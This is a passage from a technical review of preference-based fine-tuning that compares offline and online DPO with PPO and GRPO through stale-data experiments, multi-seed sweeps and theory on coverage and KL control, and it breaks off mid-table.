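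The experiment supports the idea that pairs are enough for online learning, but none of these runs used the DPO loss, so only the algebra links the result to DPO.

### Online DPO tolerated old responses better than PPO

Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, compared how well several losses work on stale data. They trained a policy, Pythia-410M, to summarize Reddit posts and treated a larger reward model's scores as the true measure of quality. The policy generated enough responses for $N$ updates, trained on all of them and then generated the next set. Every run made 256 updates, so $N = 64$ meant only four rounds of generation.

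PPO performed best when every response was fresh. It did almost as well at $N = 2$, then got steadily worse as $N$ increased further. Online DPO kept much more of its performance and was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at $N = 64$. PPO runs with different values of $N$ followed roughly the same curve of win rate against KL divergence, so stale data mainly slowed learning. A longer PPO run might have recovered some of the lost performance.

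The researchers suspected that online DPO did well because it trained on two responses per prompt and PPO on only one. To test this, they tried SFT on the better of two responses, which also lost much of its performance as the data aged. This suggests that lowering the probability of the rejected response is part of what makes DPO robust. The result seems to conflict with the shuffled-replay test of Tang and colleagues, in which shuffling did not hurt SFT on the better response. But their shuffled data still included good responses from late in the online run, while SFT in the newer experiment could only imitate an older policy's responses.

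Larger policies needed less frequent refreshing, but a larger reward model did not help. A policy with 2.8 billion parameters came close to the best result even at $N = 64$. This fits the later finding that an eight-billion-parameter model did no worse on mathematics at $s = 100$.

Noukhovitch and colleagues also tested online DPO in an asynchronous setup, in which some processors generate responses while others train the model, so the responses are always one step old. A Llama 3.1 8B chatbot won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written answers whether training was asynchronous or not. On school mathematics, a one-billion-parameter model scored 52.6% with asynchronous training and 52.2% without.

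### How stale GRPO's responses can be

Many GRPO systems reuse responses for about four updates. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) extended this to 1,024 updates in runs of 4,096, so each run generated responses only four times. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO, refresh every 4 updates | GRPO, every 1,024 | Modified GRPO, every 1,024 |
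|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6 | 18.3 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 29.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 50.3 | 41.2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 68.6 |

Ordinary GRPO lost 4 to 9 points because clipping removed more and more tokens from the update as the policy moved away from the one that generated the responses. A much wider clipping range restored fast learning at first, but then training collapsed.

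Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to wrong responses that the policy had already learned to avoid. Once one token in such a response has become extremely unlikely, the current policy would almost never write what follows it. GRPO treats each token separately, so it keeps lowering the probability of the later ones anyway. The modified version ignores a wrong response once any of its tokens falls below one ten-thousandth of its original probability. This recovered the lost performance on four of the five models. All the scores come from the checkpoint that did best on the test benchmarks, so they somewhat overstate every method's performance.

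DPO partly guards against this failure because it gives less weight to pairs that the policy has already separated. This may explain why it works well with old data, though neither study tested this.

Tian and colleagues also ran their modified GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a single round of generation, so every response came from the model before this training began. The resulting model scored 45.7, compared with 48.0 with four rounds and 47.3 with ordinary GRPO, which refreshes responses constantly. Offline training can therefore come within a few points of online training, at least on mathematics, given a suitable loss and plenty of the model's own responses.

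Other studies found very different limits on how many updates GRPO can tolerate between refreshes. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found almost no change in GRPO up to 64 updates between refreshes and a clear drop at 128. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that plain GRPO collapsed on small Llama models with a refresh every eight updates.

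The learning rate probably explains part of the disagreement. In Song and colleagues' experiments, training stayed stable if the number of updates between refreshes, multiplied by the learning rate, was below roughly $3 \times 10^{-6}$. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, refreshing every 8 updates was too slow. At $10^{-7}$, training was stable with a refresh every 16 updates but not every 32. Stability depends on how far the policy has moved since it generated the responses, and the number of updates is only a rough measure of that. Lowering the learning rate slightly can also just delay the collapse, so a run that looks stable early on may still fail.

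For semi-online DPO on mathematics with $s = 100$, the same product was $10^{-4}$, about 30 times the level at which GRPO collapsed. The DPO loss may not be the reason training tolerated this higher value, because the high epsilon reduced the actual size of the steps, and the models and batch sizes also differed. A fair test would run both losses with the same optimizer settings and refresh schedule.

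Yao et al., in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, recommend two general remedies for stale data, which are regularizing the updates and controlling which data the policy trains on. The modified GRPO controls the data by dropping wrong responses that the policy is now unlikely to produce.

### When a DPO loss matches online reinforcement learning

DPO matched online methods most closely when the policy generated its own responses, the same verifier or reward model labelled them for both methods, and the policy changed little between refreshes. Kang (2026) notes in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* that, under idealized assumptions, online DPO produces the same policies, round by round, as refitting a reward model and optimizing against it.

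Refreshing the responses is not enough if the policy seldom produces both good and bad responses to the same prompt. This probably happened when iterative DPO failed on competitive programming in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Keeping training stable also requires tuning, and one group of settings did not suit both mathematics and instruction following.

At least one commercial-scale system uses semi-online preference training. *CoRe* (2026) describes a video-search service that retrains a query-rewriting model this way every week. The paper reports that the service's experience agrees with the earlier findings, but it gives no head-to-head comparison with GRPO to support this.

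Long reasoning and agent tasks are a harder case. Lanchantin and colleagues capped responses at 2,048 tokens on mathematics and 1,024 on instructions, far below what current reasoning models write. In a longer response, the current policy can diverge from an older copy at more points, and a single label covers more decisions. Long responses also tend to be older by the time they are used in training. *Li²SAO* (2026) found that GRPO's data lagged furthest behind the policy because finished responses had to wait for the slowest one in their group. DPO would have the same delay whenever its pairs are drawn from a group. The long-reasoning DeepSeek model's weaker AIME result with two responses per prompt is a reason for caution, but it comes from only a few problems and did not involve the DPO loss.

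## Large sweeps across algorithms, model sizes and random seeds

Most of the comparisons so far trained one or two models once with each method. A sweep runs many algorithms in the same code, often at several model sizes and with several random seeds. It can show how much scores vary by chance and whether a ranking holds for more than one model. The sweeps of 2025 and 2026 gave conflicting results on whether DPO or online reinforcement learning is better, partly because some used offline DPO and one used an online version.

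### What repeated runs add

A random seed determines the order of the training data and, in online training, which responses the policy samples. Suppose methods A and B have standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$ across $k_A$ and $k_B$ seeds. The standard error of the difference between their average scores is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{k_A} + \frac{s_B^2}{k_B}}$$

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, count one method as ahead only if the gap is more than twice the standard error, and otherwise call the result a tie.

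*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) shows how far a single run can mislead. On GSM8K, a GRPO variant called Sign scored 93.6% and Dr. GRPO scored 82.2% with the same seed. Sign's other four seeds averaged 83.9%, only two points above Dr. GRPO's average over seven seeds.

Testing many algorithms raises the risk of false positives. With 19 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive is 62%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.26% here.

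A shared codebase removes many of the implementation differences that weakened early PPO baselines, but the shared settings may still suit some algorithms better than others.

### Online training led by nine points at one model size

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports about 240 runs on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. All training used school mathematics problems from GSM8K. SFT used the dataset's reference solutions, the offline preference methods used pairs of answers the model had generated, and GRPO sampled four new answers per problem. KTO, one of the offline methods, learns from single responses marked good or bad. At 7B, Li used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

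| GSM8K accuracy (%) | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| GRPO (token-level) | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

At 1.5B parameters, GRPO led DPO by 8.9 points. Both averages come from three seeds, with standard deviations of about 0.6. A separate set of five DPO runs varied more, with a standard deviation of 2.3. Even with those figures, the lead is more than seven standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

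At 0.5B, DPO was 1.5 points ahead of GRPO, or about 20 of the 1,319 test problems. The size of the test set alone gives that difference a standard error of up to about 1.8 points, so this result is a tie. Li also tested the 0.5B models without worked examples and the 1.5B models with eight, so the two groups differed in more than size.

Li ranks design choices by their effect on scores and estimates that the choice between online and offline training makes a difference of about nine points. That estimate rests on one model size and one benchmark. There are no online results at 3B or 7B because each reinforcement learning run needed two GPUs. The other two online losses did much worse at 1.5B: GSPO, a sentence-level version of GRPO, scored 39.6% and CISPO scored 5.2%, though both were measured after the first of three epochs. CISPO's training had clearly failed, with clipping affecting 73%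 to 85% of the updates.

The nine-point gap also can't be attributed solely to generating new responses during training, because the loss function changed too. Li separately tested 20 variants, including an "online DPO" that scored 48.4%, about the same as ordinary DPO. But that variant probably did not generate new responses, because the variants' runs took 14 to 27 minutes on one GPU, like the offline runs, while GRPO took about 84 minutes on two.

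### The gap vanished on harder problems

Li also tested the 1.5B models on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Five methods that had differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K were within 0.54 points of each other on MATH, from 26.5% for DPO to 27.0% for SFT. GRPO fell from first to fourth, and SimPO rose from last to second. At that sample size, each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the new order could be due to chance.

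Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training. The result fits that conclusion, but none of these models trained on competition problems, so the choice could still matter for competition mathematics. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on such problems, online DPO beat offline DPO by five points on MATH-500.

### How answer format changed the ranking

Li's main results use strict scoring, which counts an answer only if it appears in the expected format. Flexible scoring tries to extract the answer from any format. The two methods of scoring give very different results:

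| Model | Method | Strict (%) | Flexible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Starting model | 10.7 | 62.9 |
| | SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 |
| | DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 |
| | SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 |
| 7B, LoRA | SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| | DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| | IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| | KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| | SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |

The 3B starting model could solve most of the problems but seldom wrote its answers in the required form. SFT raised its score by about 7 points under strict scoring but lowered it by 19 points under flexible scoring, and DPO and SimPO lowered the flexible score slightly more. Much of the jump in accuracy from 3B to 7B, which Li attributes to model size, reflects this format problem.

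Formatting also accounts for much of the reported reversal at 7B, where SimPO went from worst to best. With flexible scoring, SimPO is fourth of five and DPO is first. SimPO's strict score may be higher than its flexible one because the model sometimes writes more numbers after a correctly formatted answer, which can make the flexible extraction pick the wrong number. Under both kinds of scoring, SFT beat DPO at 1.5B and lost to it at 7B. This reversal involves only SFT and offline methods, so it doesn't show whether online training keeps its lead in larger models.

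A verifier that requires a particular format can also reward formatting during online training. That may have contributed to GRPO's lead on GSM8K, although strict and flexible scores differed by at most 1.5 points for all the offline methods at 1.5B. Li gives no flexible score for GRPO.

### Seeds that changed nothing

After the first round of runs, Li found that changing the seed had no effect on most of the offline training. The training code never passed the seed to the program that ordered the data, so that program always used its default seed of 0. DPO at 1.5B scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds because the three runs were identical.

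Li fixed the error and repeated the five offline methods at 1.5B. DPO then scored 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%, all below the original figure, and SimPO's average fell from 43.4% to 38.7%, but the order of the methods stayed the same. At 3B, two DPO runs scored 16.5% and 12.4%, a gap as large as the one between SFT and DPO at that size. Li did not repeat the 0.5B or 7B runs, so the reported spreads of zero at those sizes do not measure how stable the results are.

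The bug also complicates the study of 20 DPO-style loss functions, each run with five seeds at 1.5B parameters. Twelve of them had identical final loss values across all five seeds, yet the accuracy of each varied by at least 0.6 points. Li does not explain how both can be true.

No loss in that study significantly beat ordinary DPO after the Bonferroni correction. But the test was not very sensitive, because with spreads this large and only five seeds, a loss would have needed a lead of roughly six points to reach significance. ORPO, which combines SFT with a preference term, scored 4.1 points above DPO, which was not enough. The study gives little reason to prefer a newer loss, but it does not support Li's estimate that the choice of loss changes scores by only about one point.

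SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points, possibly because of its settings. Li gave it the same $\beta$ as DPO, 0.1, although SimPO divides log-probabilities by response length. If the chosen response's average log-probability per token is 0.2 higher than the rejected response's, SimPO's margin is 0.02, far below Li's target of 0.5.

### The best learning rate depends on model size

Li used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for every method and size, including the LoRA runs, which usually need a higher one. This may be part of the reason the 7B SFT model gained only 0.6 points.

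In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6B to 14B, with DPO at many combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. At 4B, the best and worst combinations differed by about 295 Elo points, which means the best would win about 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. That difference was larger than the 176-point gain from DPO over the SFT model, and the worst DPO runs fell below the SFT model.

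The estimated best learning rate rose from 0.6B to 1.7B and then fell as models grew to 14B. It also depended on the benchmarks. At 4B, the best run on chat used a learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-7}$, while the best run on fixed tests such as GSM8K used a rate five times higher. A sweep that uses one learning rate for all sizes can therefore produce a change in ranking that has little to do with size itself. Results from small models also may not hold for large ones. Two judge models ranked nine DPO settings in nearly the same order at 1.7B and above, but their rankings had a correlation of −0.27 at 0.6B.

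Mahadik and colleagues tested only DPO, so their results cannot show whether an online method would be less sensitive to these settings.

### Online DPO beat PPO in a sweep of 3,500 runs

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, ran the largest sweep that includes both DPO and PPO. It covered 17 algorithms according to the abstract, but 18 appear in the main results. They trained two-billion-parameter Gemma models on TL;DR and HH. They used a learned reward model for both datasets, and a rule-based reward as an alternative for TL;DR. For each algorithm, they tried three values each of the learning rate, the KL penalty weight and one algorithm-specific setting.

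They used an online version of DPO that collected new preferences during training. The comparison with PPO is therefore mainly between two ways of learning from fresh responses, and it provides little evidence about offline DPO. The table gives win rates against the SFT model for selected algorithms, as judged by a seven-billion-parameter Gemma model.

| Algorithm | TL;DR | HH |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
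| Online DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE | 64% | 67% |
| Training on the best of N responses | 68% | 58% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |

Averaged over the two tasks, DPO tied for second and PPO came ninth. Each win rate comes from 200 prompts, so a difference between two algorithms has a standard error of nearly five points. DPO led PPO by 11 points on TL;DR and 10 on HH. Each lead is just over two standard errors, and together they are hard to attribute to the choice of prompts. The difference between GRPO and DPO is too small to show which is better.

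The judge also adds uncertainty, since Spangher and colleagues put its accuracy at about 70%. If its mistakes were random, even a model that was always better than the SFT model would win only about 70% of comparisons. GRPO won 75% on TL;DR, which suggests either that these pairs were unusually easy to judge or that the judge favoured something the reward model had also rewarded. The judge and the reward model were both Gemma models, so they may well have shared some biases.

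PPO may also have done better with more tuning. The search did not cover batch size or advantage normalization, the changes that had helped PPO most in Xu and colleagues' code experiments. PPO's best TL;DR run sampled responses at a temperature of 2, the highest value tested, which makes sampling unusually random. On every task, DPO's best learning rate was the lowest one tested, so DPO might also have improved with a wider search.

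Other sweeps also show that one online method does not represent the rest well. Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 runs, 96 of them with language models. When they trained a 3B Qwen model on mathematics, GRPO outperformed one version of PPO at batches of about 1,000 responses or more, but only matched two other versions that relied less on the value function's predictions. PPO generally did better with small batches. Whether DPO beats "online RL" can therefore depend on which online method a study uses and on its batch size.

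### Offline DPO at equal KL divergence

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues compared offline DPO with PPO and GRPO over the same range of KL divergence. They trained Zephyr-7B to respond safely to harmful prompts and Pythia-1B to summarize Reddit posts, with 13 to 18 runs for each method on each task. They also used samples from the starting model to estimate the highest average reward any policy could reach at a given divergence.

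The table shows the gain in reward over the starting model. Each run counts at its highest point within the KL range.

| Method | Safety, best run | Safety, median run | Summaries, best run | Summaries, median run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.12 | 2.07 | 0.282 | 0.253 |
| PPO | 2.08 | 1.70 | 0.214 | 0.145 |
| Offline DPO | 1.69 | 1.36 | 0.218 | 0.194 |
| Estimated limit | 2.76 | – | 0.387 | – |

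On safety, offline DPO clearly trailed both online methods, PPO and GRPO. On summarization, DPO's best run matched PPO's best but scored well below GRPO's. DPO's median summarization run beat PPO's, which fits its reputation for being easier to run. GRPO was the least sensitive to its settings on safety, and its worst run there beat DPO's best.

This measure favours online training, because PPO and GRPO trained directly on scores from the reward model used to evaluate the results, while DPO learned only from the preference data used to train that reward model. DPO's best runs used the lowest learning rate and $\beta$ tested for safety and the highest tested for summarization, so its best settings may lie outside the tested range on both tasks.

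Monteiro Paes and colleagues repeated PPO and GRPO, but not DPO, with five seeds. In these repeats, they measured the area under the curve of reward against KL divergence. On safety, PPO scored 4.8 to 5.1 and GRPO 3.8 to 4.2, although GRPO ranks above PPO by highest reward. Scores varied little across seeds, so the change in ranking comes from the choice of summary measure.

### Image generation: DPO led on familiar prompts

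Offline DPO had the advantage in one comparison outside language. Tong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT*, trained Janus-Pro, a model that generates images token by token, with DPO and GRPO. Both methods used the same 5,600 prompts, reward models and number of images per prompt. For DPO, the model generated all its images before training, and each prompt's highest- and lowest-scoring images formed a pair.

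On T2I-CompBench, the benchmark that supplied the training prompts, DPO beat GRPO by 2.0 to 7.8 points with all five reward models. On GenEval, which uses short prompts in a fixed template, GRPO beat DPO by 0.6 to 1.9 points with all four reward models tested. With two of those four, DPO scored below the starting model.

The results tables don't report the spread across seeds, so any one of the GenEval gaps could be noise, although all four are in the same direction. DPO's lead on T2I-CompBench is larger and just as consistent, which shows that online training does not always do better on the task used for training, even with the same prompts and reward model. But the GRPO runs used only four images per group, and DPO benefited from pairs from the model's own output.

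### How large a gap needs to be

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much math scores vary between seeds. It trained four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5B to 14B, with GRPO and five seeds each. The standard deviations on GSM8K and MATH-500 ranged from 1.1 to 2.3 points. If DPO varies as much, the gap between one DPO run and one GRPO run must be about 3 to 6.5 points to exceed two standard errors.

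GRPO's lead over DPO on GSM8K at 1.5B is well above this. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, offline DPO's five-point deficit on MATH-500 falls within the uncertain range, but offline DPO also trailed on the other two test sets. Most differences among DPO-style losses, and those between online DPO and GRPO, are too small or inconsistent to show which method is better. The guide does not apply directly to PPO's 0.7-point lead in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, because averaging over many benchmarks and five datasets reduces the noise.

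The effect of model size remains largely untested. Only Li ran both offline DPO and an online method on the same task at more than one size, and both sizes, 0.5B and 1.5B, are small. Tang and colleagues found that the gap between offline and online methods shrank slowly as model size increased, but they used a different loss and a simulated judge.

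## What theory predicts about when the two methods differ

Experiments have found gaps of very different sizes between DPO and online reinforcement learning, and sometimes none. Theory predicts no gap under ideal conditions. Researchers have proposed several departures from those conditions that could cause one, and each leads to different predictions about when online training should help.

### When both methods reach the same policy

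Swamy and colleagues compare direct training on preference pairs with two-stage training, which fits a reward model to the same pairs and then optimizes a policy against it. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that the language model can represent. Every policy implies a reward function, namely the log-probability it gives each response. Their first theorem assumes that the reward model can represent exactly these implied rewards and no others, and that both methods optimize perfectly. It also leaves out the reference model, so an entropy bonus $\mathbb{H}(\pi)$, which favours spreading probability over many responses, replaces the KL penalty. Then

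$$\underset{\pi \in \Pi}{\arg\max} \sum_i \log \sigma\Big(\log \frac{\pi(y_c^i \mid x^i)}{\pi(y_r^i \mid x^i)}\Big) \;=\; \underset{\pi \in \Pi}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] + \mathbb{H}(\pi)$$

The left side is direct training, and the right side is two-stage training with the best-fitting reward model $\hat r$.

Fitting the reward model and training the policy directly minimize the same loss over the same functions, so the best-fitting reward model is $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that direct training finds. The reinforcement learning stage then maximizes expected reward plus entropy, which gives a policy proportional to $\exp(\hat r)$, and this is the same policy $\hat\pi$.

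A second theorem adds back the reference model and the KL penalty and establishes the same result for DPO, under the further assumption that the language model can represent the best of all possible policies. Both theorems hold regardless of how many preference pairs there are or which responses they contain, so a shortage of data cannot make the methods differ unless another assumption also fails.

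Swamy and colleagues prove a related result for SPIN, a method that treats a human-written response as the chosen one and the policy's own response as the rejected one. With a linear loss, SPIN's average update is the same as ordinary SFT's. The policy's own samples contribute only the average gradient of their log-probability, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to one.

Real training breaks the assumptions of the equivalence theorems in several ways:

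- The reward model and the policy represent different functions. A reward model gives a finished response one score, whereas a policy's implied reward is a sum over tokens, and the probabilities must add up to one at every token. The two can also differ greatly in size. InstructGPT paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.
- Optimization is inexact, as PPO's was in the original DPO paper's sentiment test.
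- The best policy may be one that the language model cannot represent.
- Many solutions can fit a limited dataset equally well. The theorems equate the two methods' sets of solutions, but a training run ends at only one of them.
- The two runs often differ in $\beta$, prompts or reward processing, so they optimize different objectives.

Swamy and colleagues tried to meet most of these conditions in an experiment and still found that online DPO beat offline DPO, so at least one of the remaining differences matters.

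### A response missing from the data

Xu and colleagues argue that the DPO loss has too many solutions. Let $\Pi_{\mathrm{PPO}}$ be the policies that can result from fitting a reward model to a dataset and optimizing against it exactly, and let $\Pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ be the policies that minimize the DPO loss on that dataset. Their theorem is

$$\Pi_{\mathrm{PPO}} \subsetneq \Pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}$$

Every PPO solution also minimizes the DPO loss, including solutions that exploit errors in the reward model, but PPO cannot produce some DPO solutions. By the algebra behind DPO, a PPO solution's implicit reward equals the reward model's score up to a constant for each prompt, so its DPO loss equals the reward model's loss, which is already as low as possible.

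The second part rests on an example with three possible responses and a single preference pair, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \log\big(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\big)$$

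The loss depends only on the ratio $b/a$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a policy with probabilities of 0.99, 0.01 and 0 has a loss of about 0.49, and so does one with 0.099, 0.001 and 0.9. The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b = 0$, even if 90% of the probability has moved to $y_3$. PPO cannot reach that policy because its exact solution multiplies the reference model's probabilities, and the reference model gives $y_3$ a probability of zero.

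The zero probability in that example is unrealistic, because a language model gives every response some probability, however small. Suppose the reference model gives $y_3$ a probability of one in a million. No pair includes $y_3$, so its score doesn't affect the reward model's loss. With $\beta = 0.1$, a score only 1.53 higher than that of $y_1$ would make exact PPO produce $y_3$ nine times as often as $y_1$. When every response has a positive reference probability, each DPO solution corresponds to some reward model that fits the data equally well, so DPO and PPO have essentially the same set of solutions. Any practical difference must then come from which solution each method tends to find.

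*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) raises two other objections to the example. The example supposes that $y_1$ always beats $y_2$, which under the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward, and it lets DPO's implicit reward be wrong by any amount. The first problem is easy to repair, because if raters sometimes preferred $y_2$, the DPO loss would determine the ratio of the probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$ but still leave the probability of $y_3$ unconstrained. The second is more serious, because the probabilities a trained network assigns to responses missing from its data are not arbitrary.

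Xu and colleagues also ran a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses. The policy and the reward model were small neural networks, each prompt had one best response, and the preference data covered only some of the pairs. Both DPO and the reward model gave high values to some responses missing from the data. DPO raised the probability of one such response from 0.11 in the reference model to 0.23. PPO gave the missing responses low probability and learned the best ones.

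The simulation partly answers the objection about zero probability, since this response started with a probability of 0.11. But the theorem alone does not explain PPO's success there, because a reward model with a large enough error could have led PPO to the same response. The result depends on how the two networks generalized, and it shows that DPO can drift this way, but not how often. Xu and colleagues' larger experiments match the concern more closely, since DPO's performance dropped much more than PPO's when the starting model was far from the preference data.

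### Why DPO needs broader coverage

Song and colleagues study the same weakness while requiring DPO's implicit reward to be accurate on average. They assume that the reference model generates the preference data, and they judge a policy by its true expected reward minus the KL penalty, written $J(\pi)$. They then distinguish two kinds of coverage. Global coverage requires that, for every possible policy,

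$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\mathrm{glo}}$$

Local coverage requires a similar bound, with constant $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$, only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model. Since this is a smaller set of policies, $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$ is never larger than $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses. For DPO, the learned reward is the implicit one. Up to constant factors, the shortfalls from the best policy $\pi^*$ satisfy

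$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}) \lesssim C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}, \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{online}}) \lesssim C_{\mathrm{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

DPO's guarantee depends on how well the data cover every response a policy might produce, while the online guarantee depends only on how well the data cover responses that policies near the reference model might produce.

The difference comes from the KL penalty. Online methods estimate it on the policy's own responses throughout training, so they can penalize the policy for drifting from the reference model anywhere. DPO compares the two only on stored responses.

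If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the policy that exactly optimizes the online objective has a KL divergence from the reference model of at most $2R/\beta$. The reference model incurs no KL penalty, and no policy can score more than $2R$ above it, so a penalty larger than $2R$ would outweigh any gain in reward. Developers often clip or normalize rewards, so it is realistic to assume that the scores are bounded. DPO's implicit reward has no natural bound. Online training can fail in the same way as DPO if the reward model's scores are also unbounded, as Song and colleagues acknowledge.

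They show that DPO needs global coverage by returning to the example of three responses, where the reference model again gives $y_3$ zero probability. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the implicit reward is too low by 0.01 on both $y_1$ and $y_2$. Their combined probability falls to $e^{-0.1}$, about 90.5%, and the other 9.5% goes to $y_3$. The KL divergence is then infinite and $J$ is minus infinity, even though the implicit reward is almost correct on every response in the data. They prove a similar result for IPO, the related method that Tang and colleagues used.

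Real language models never reach that extreme, but the loss can still be severe. If each token in a 100-token response has a 1% chance, the whole response has a probability of $10^{-200}$. Moving 9.5% of the policy's probability to such a response would add about 44 to the KL divergence.

The online guarantee can be just as loose. With rewards between −5 and 5 and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL limit is 100. A policy within that limit could always produce a response that has probability $e^{-100}$ under the reference model, which makes $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$ at least $10^{43}$. Song and colleagues note this exponential growth and assume that $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$ is reasonably small. Their theorems give online training a better worst case but do not predict the size of the gap in an actual run.

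### When moving probability to unseen responses helps

Moving probability away from the responses in the data is not always harmful. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses described by 16 shared features and drew 10,000 preference pairs from only 50 of the responses. The best response was among the other 50. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning made the preferred responses in the data less likely and the unseen best response more likely. Because the responses shared features, both methods could generalize from the seen responses to the unseen ones.

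They then removed the shared features, so that data on one response gave no information about any other. With 500 responses and data on half of them, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, even though the data gave no information about their quality. The falling probability of chosen responses, which Lambert and Tang and colleagues observed in language models, is therefore ambiguous evidence, because whether it does harm depends on how well the model generalizes.

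### Adding a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO

If DPO's main problem is that it cannot measure its own drift, a KL penalty on fresh responses should help. Song and colleagues tested this with Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on stored preference pairs, then samples new responses from the policy to estimate the KL divergence. These responses don't need labels, so HyPO needs no reward model or value function, but it loses DPO's advantage of not generating text during training.

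The comparison of HyPO with DPO used TL;DR, Pythia models and three random seeds. The win rates are based on GPT-4's judgments, and the figures after the ± signs are standard deviations.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | DPO | 42.2% ± 2.5 | 44.9 ± 1.3 |
| | HyPO | 46.4% ± 2.4 | 27.1 ± 2.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | DPO | 44.4% ± 0.4 | 69.0 ± 3.1 |
| | HyPO | 50.5% ± 1.9 | 49.0 ± 4.2 |

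The gain is clear for the larger model and about two standard errors for the smaller one. After five epochs of training, the larger model also stayed closer to the reference model with HyPO than with DPO.

The effect was smaller in general chat. Training only the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with DPO raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.0% to 28.4%, while training them with HyPO raised it to 30.7%. DPO lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

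These results support the idea that weak control of the KL divergence hurts DPO. Fresh samples may not be the only fix, since stopping DPO earlier or raising $\beta$ might have brought some of the same benefit. HyPO's win rate on TL;DR remained below published PPO results from a similar setup, and Song and colleagues suggest that learned reward models may generalize better than DPO's implicit reward.

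Swamy and colleagues agree that coverage contributes to the gap but doubt that it explains all of it. Their offline and online runs used the same regularizer and still differed, and other researchers have found that online training helps on tasks where staying close to the reference model has little value. They also point out that SimPO performs well on several benchmarks without a reference model. That argument is less convincing, since SimPO did badly in both Li's sweep and the Tülu 3 tests, though its settings may have been the reason.

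### When a model cannot represent the truth

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that the models can represent the true reward and the best policy. They first assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimization, so only the models' limits can cause a performance gap. Like Song and colleagues, they judge policies by true reward minus the KL penalty.

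| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
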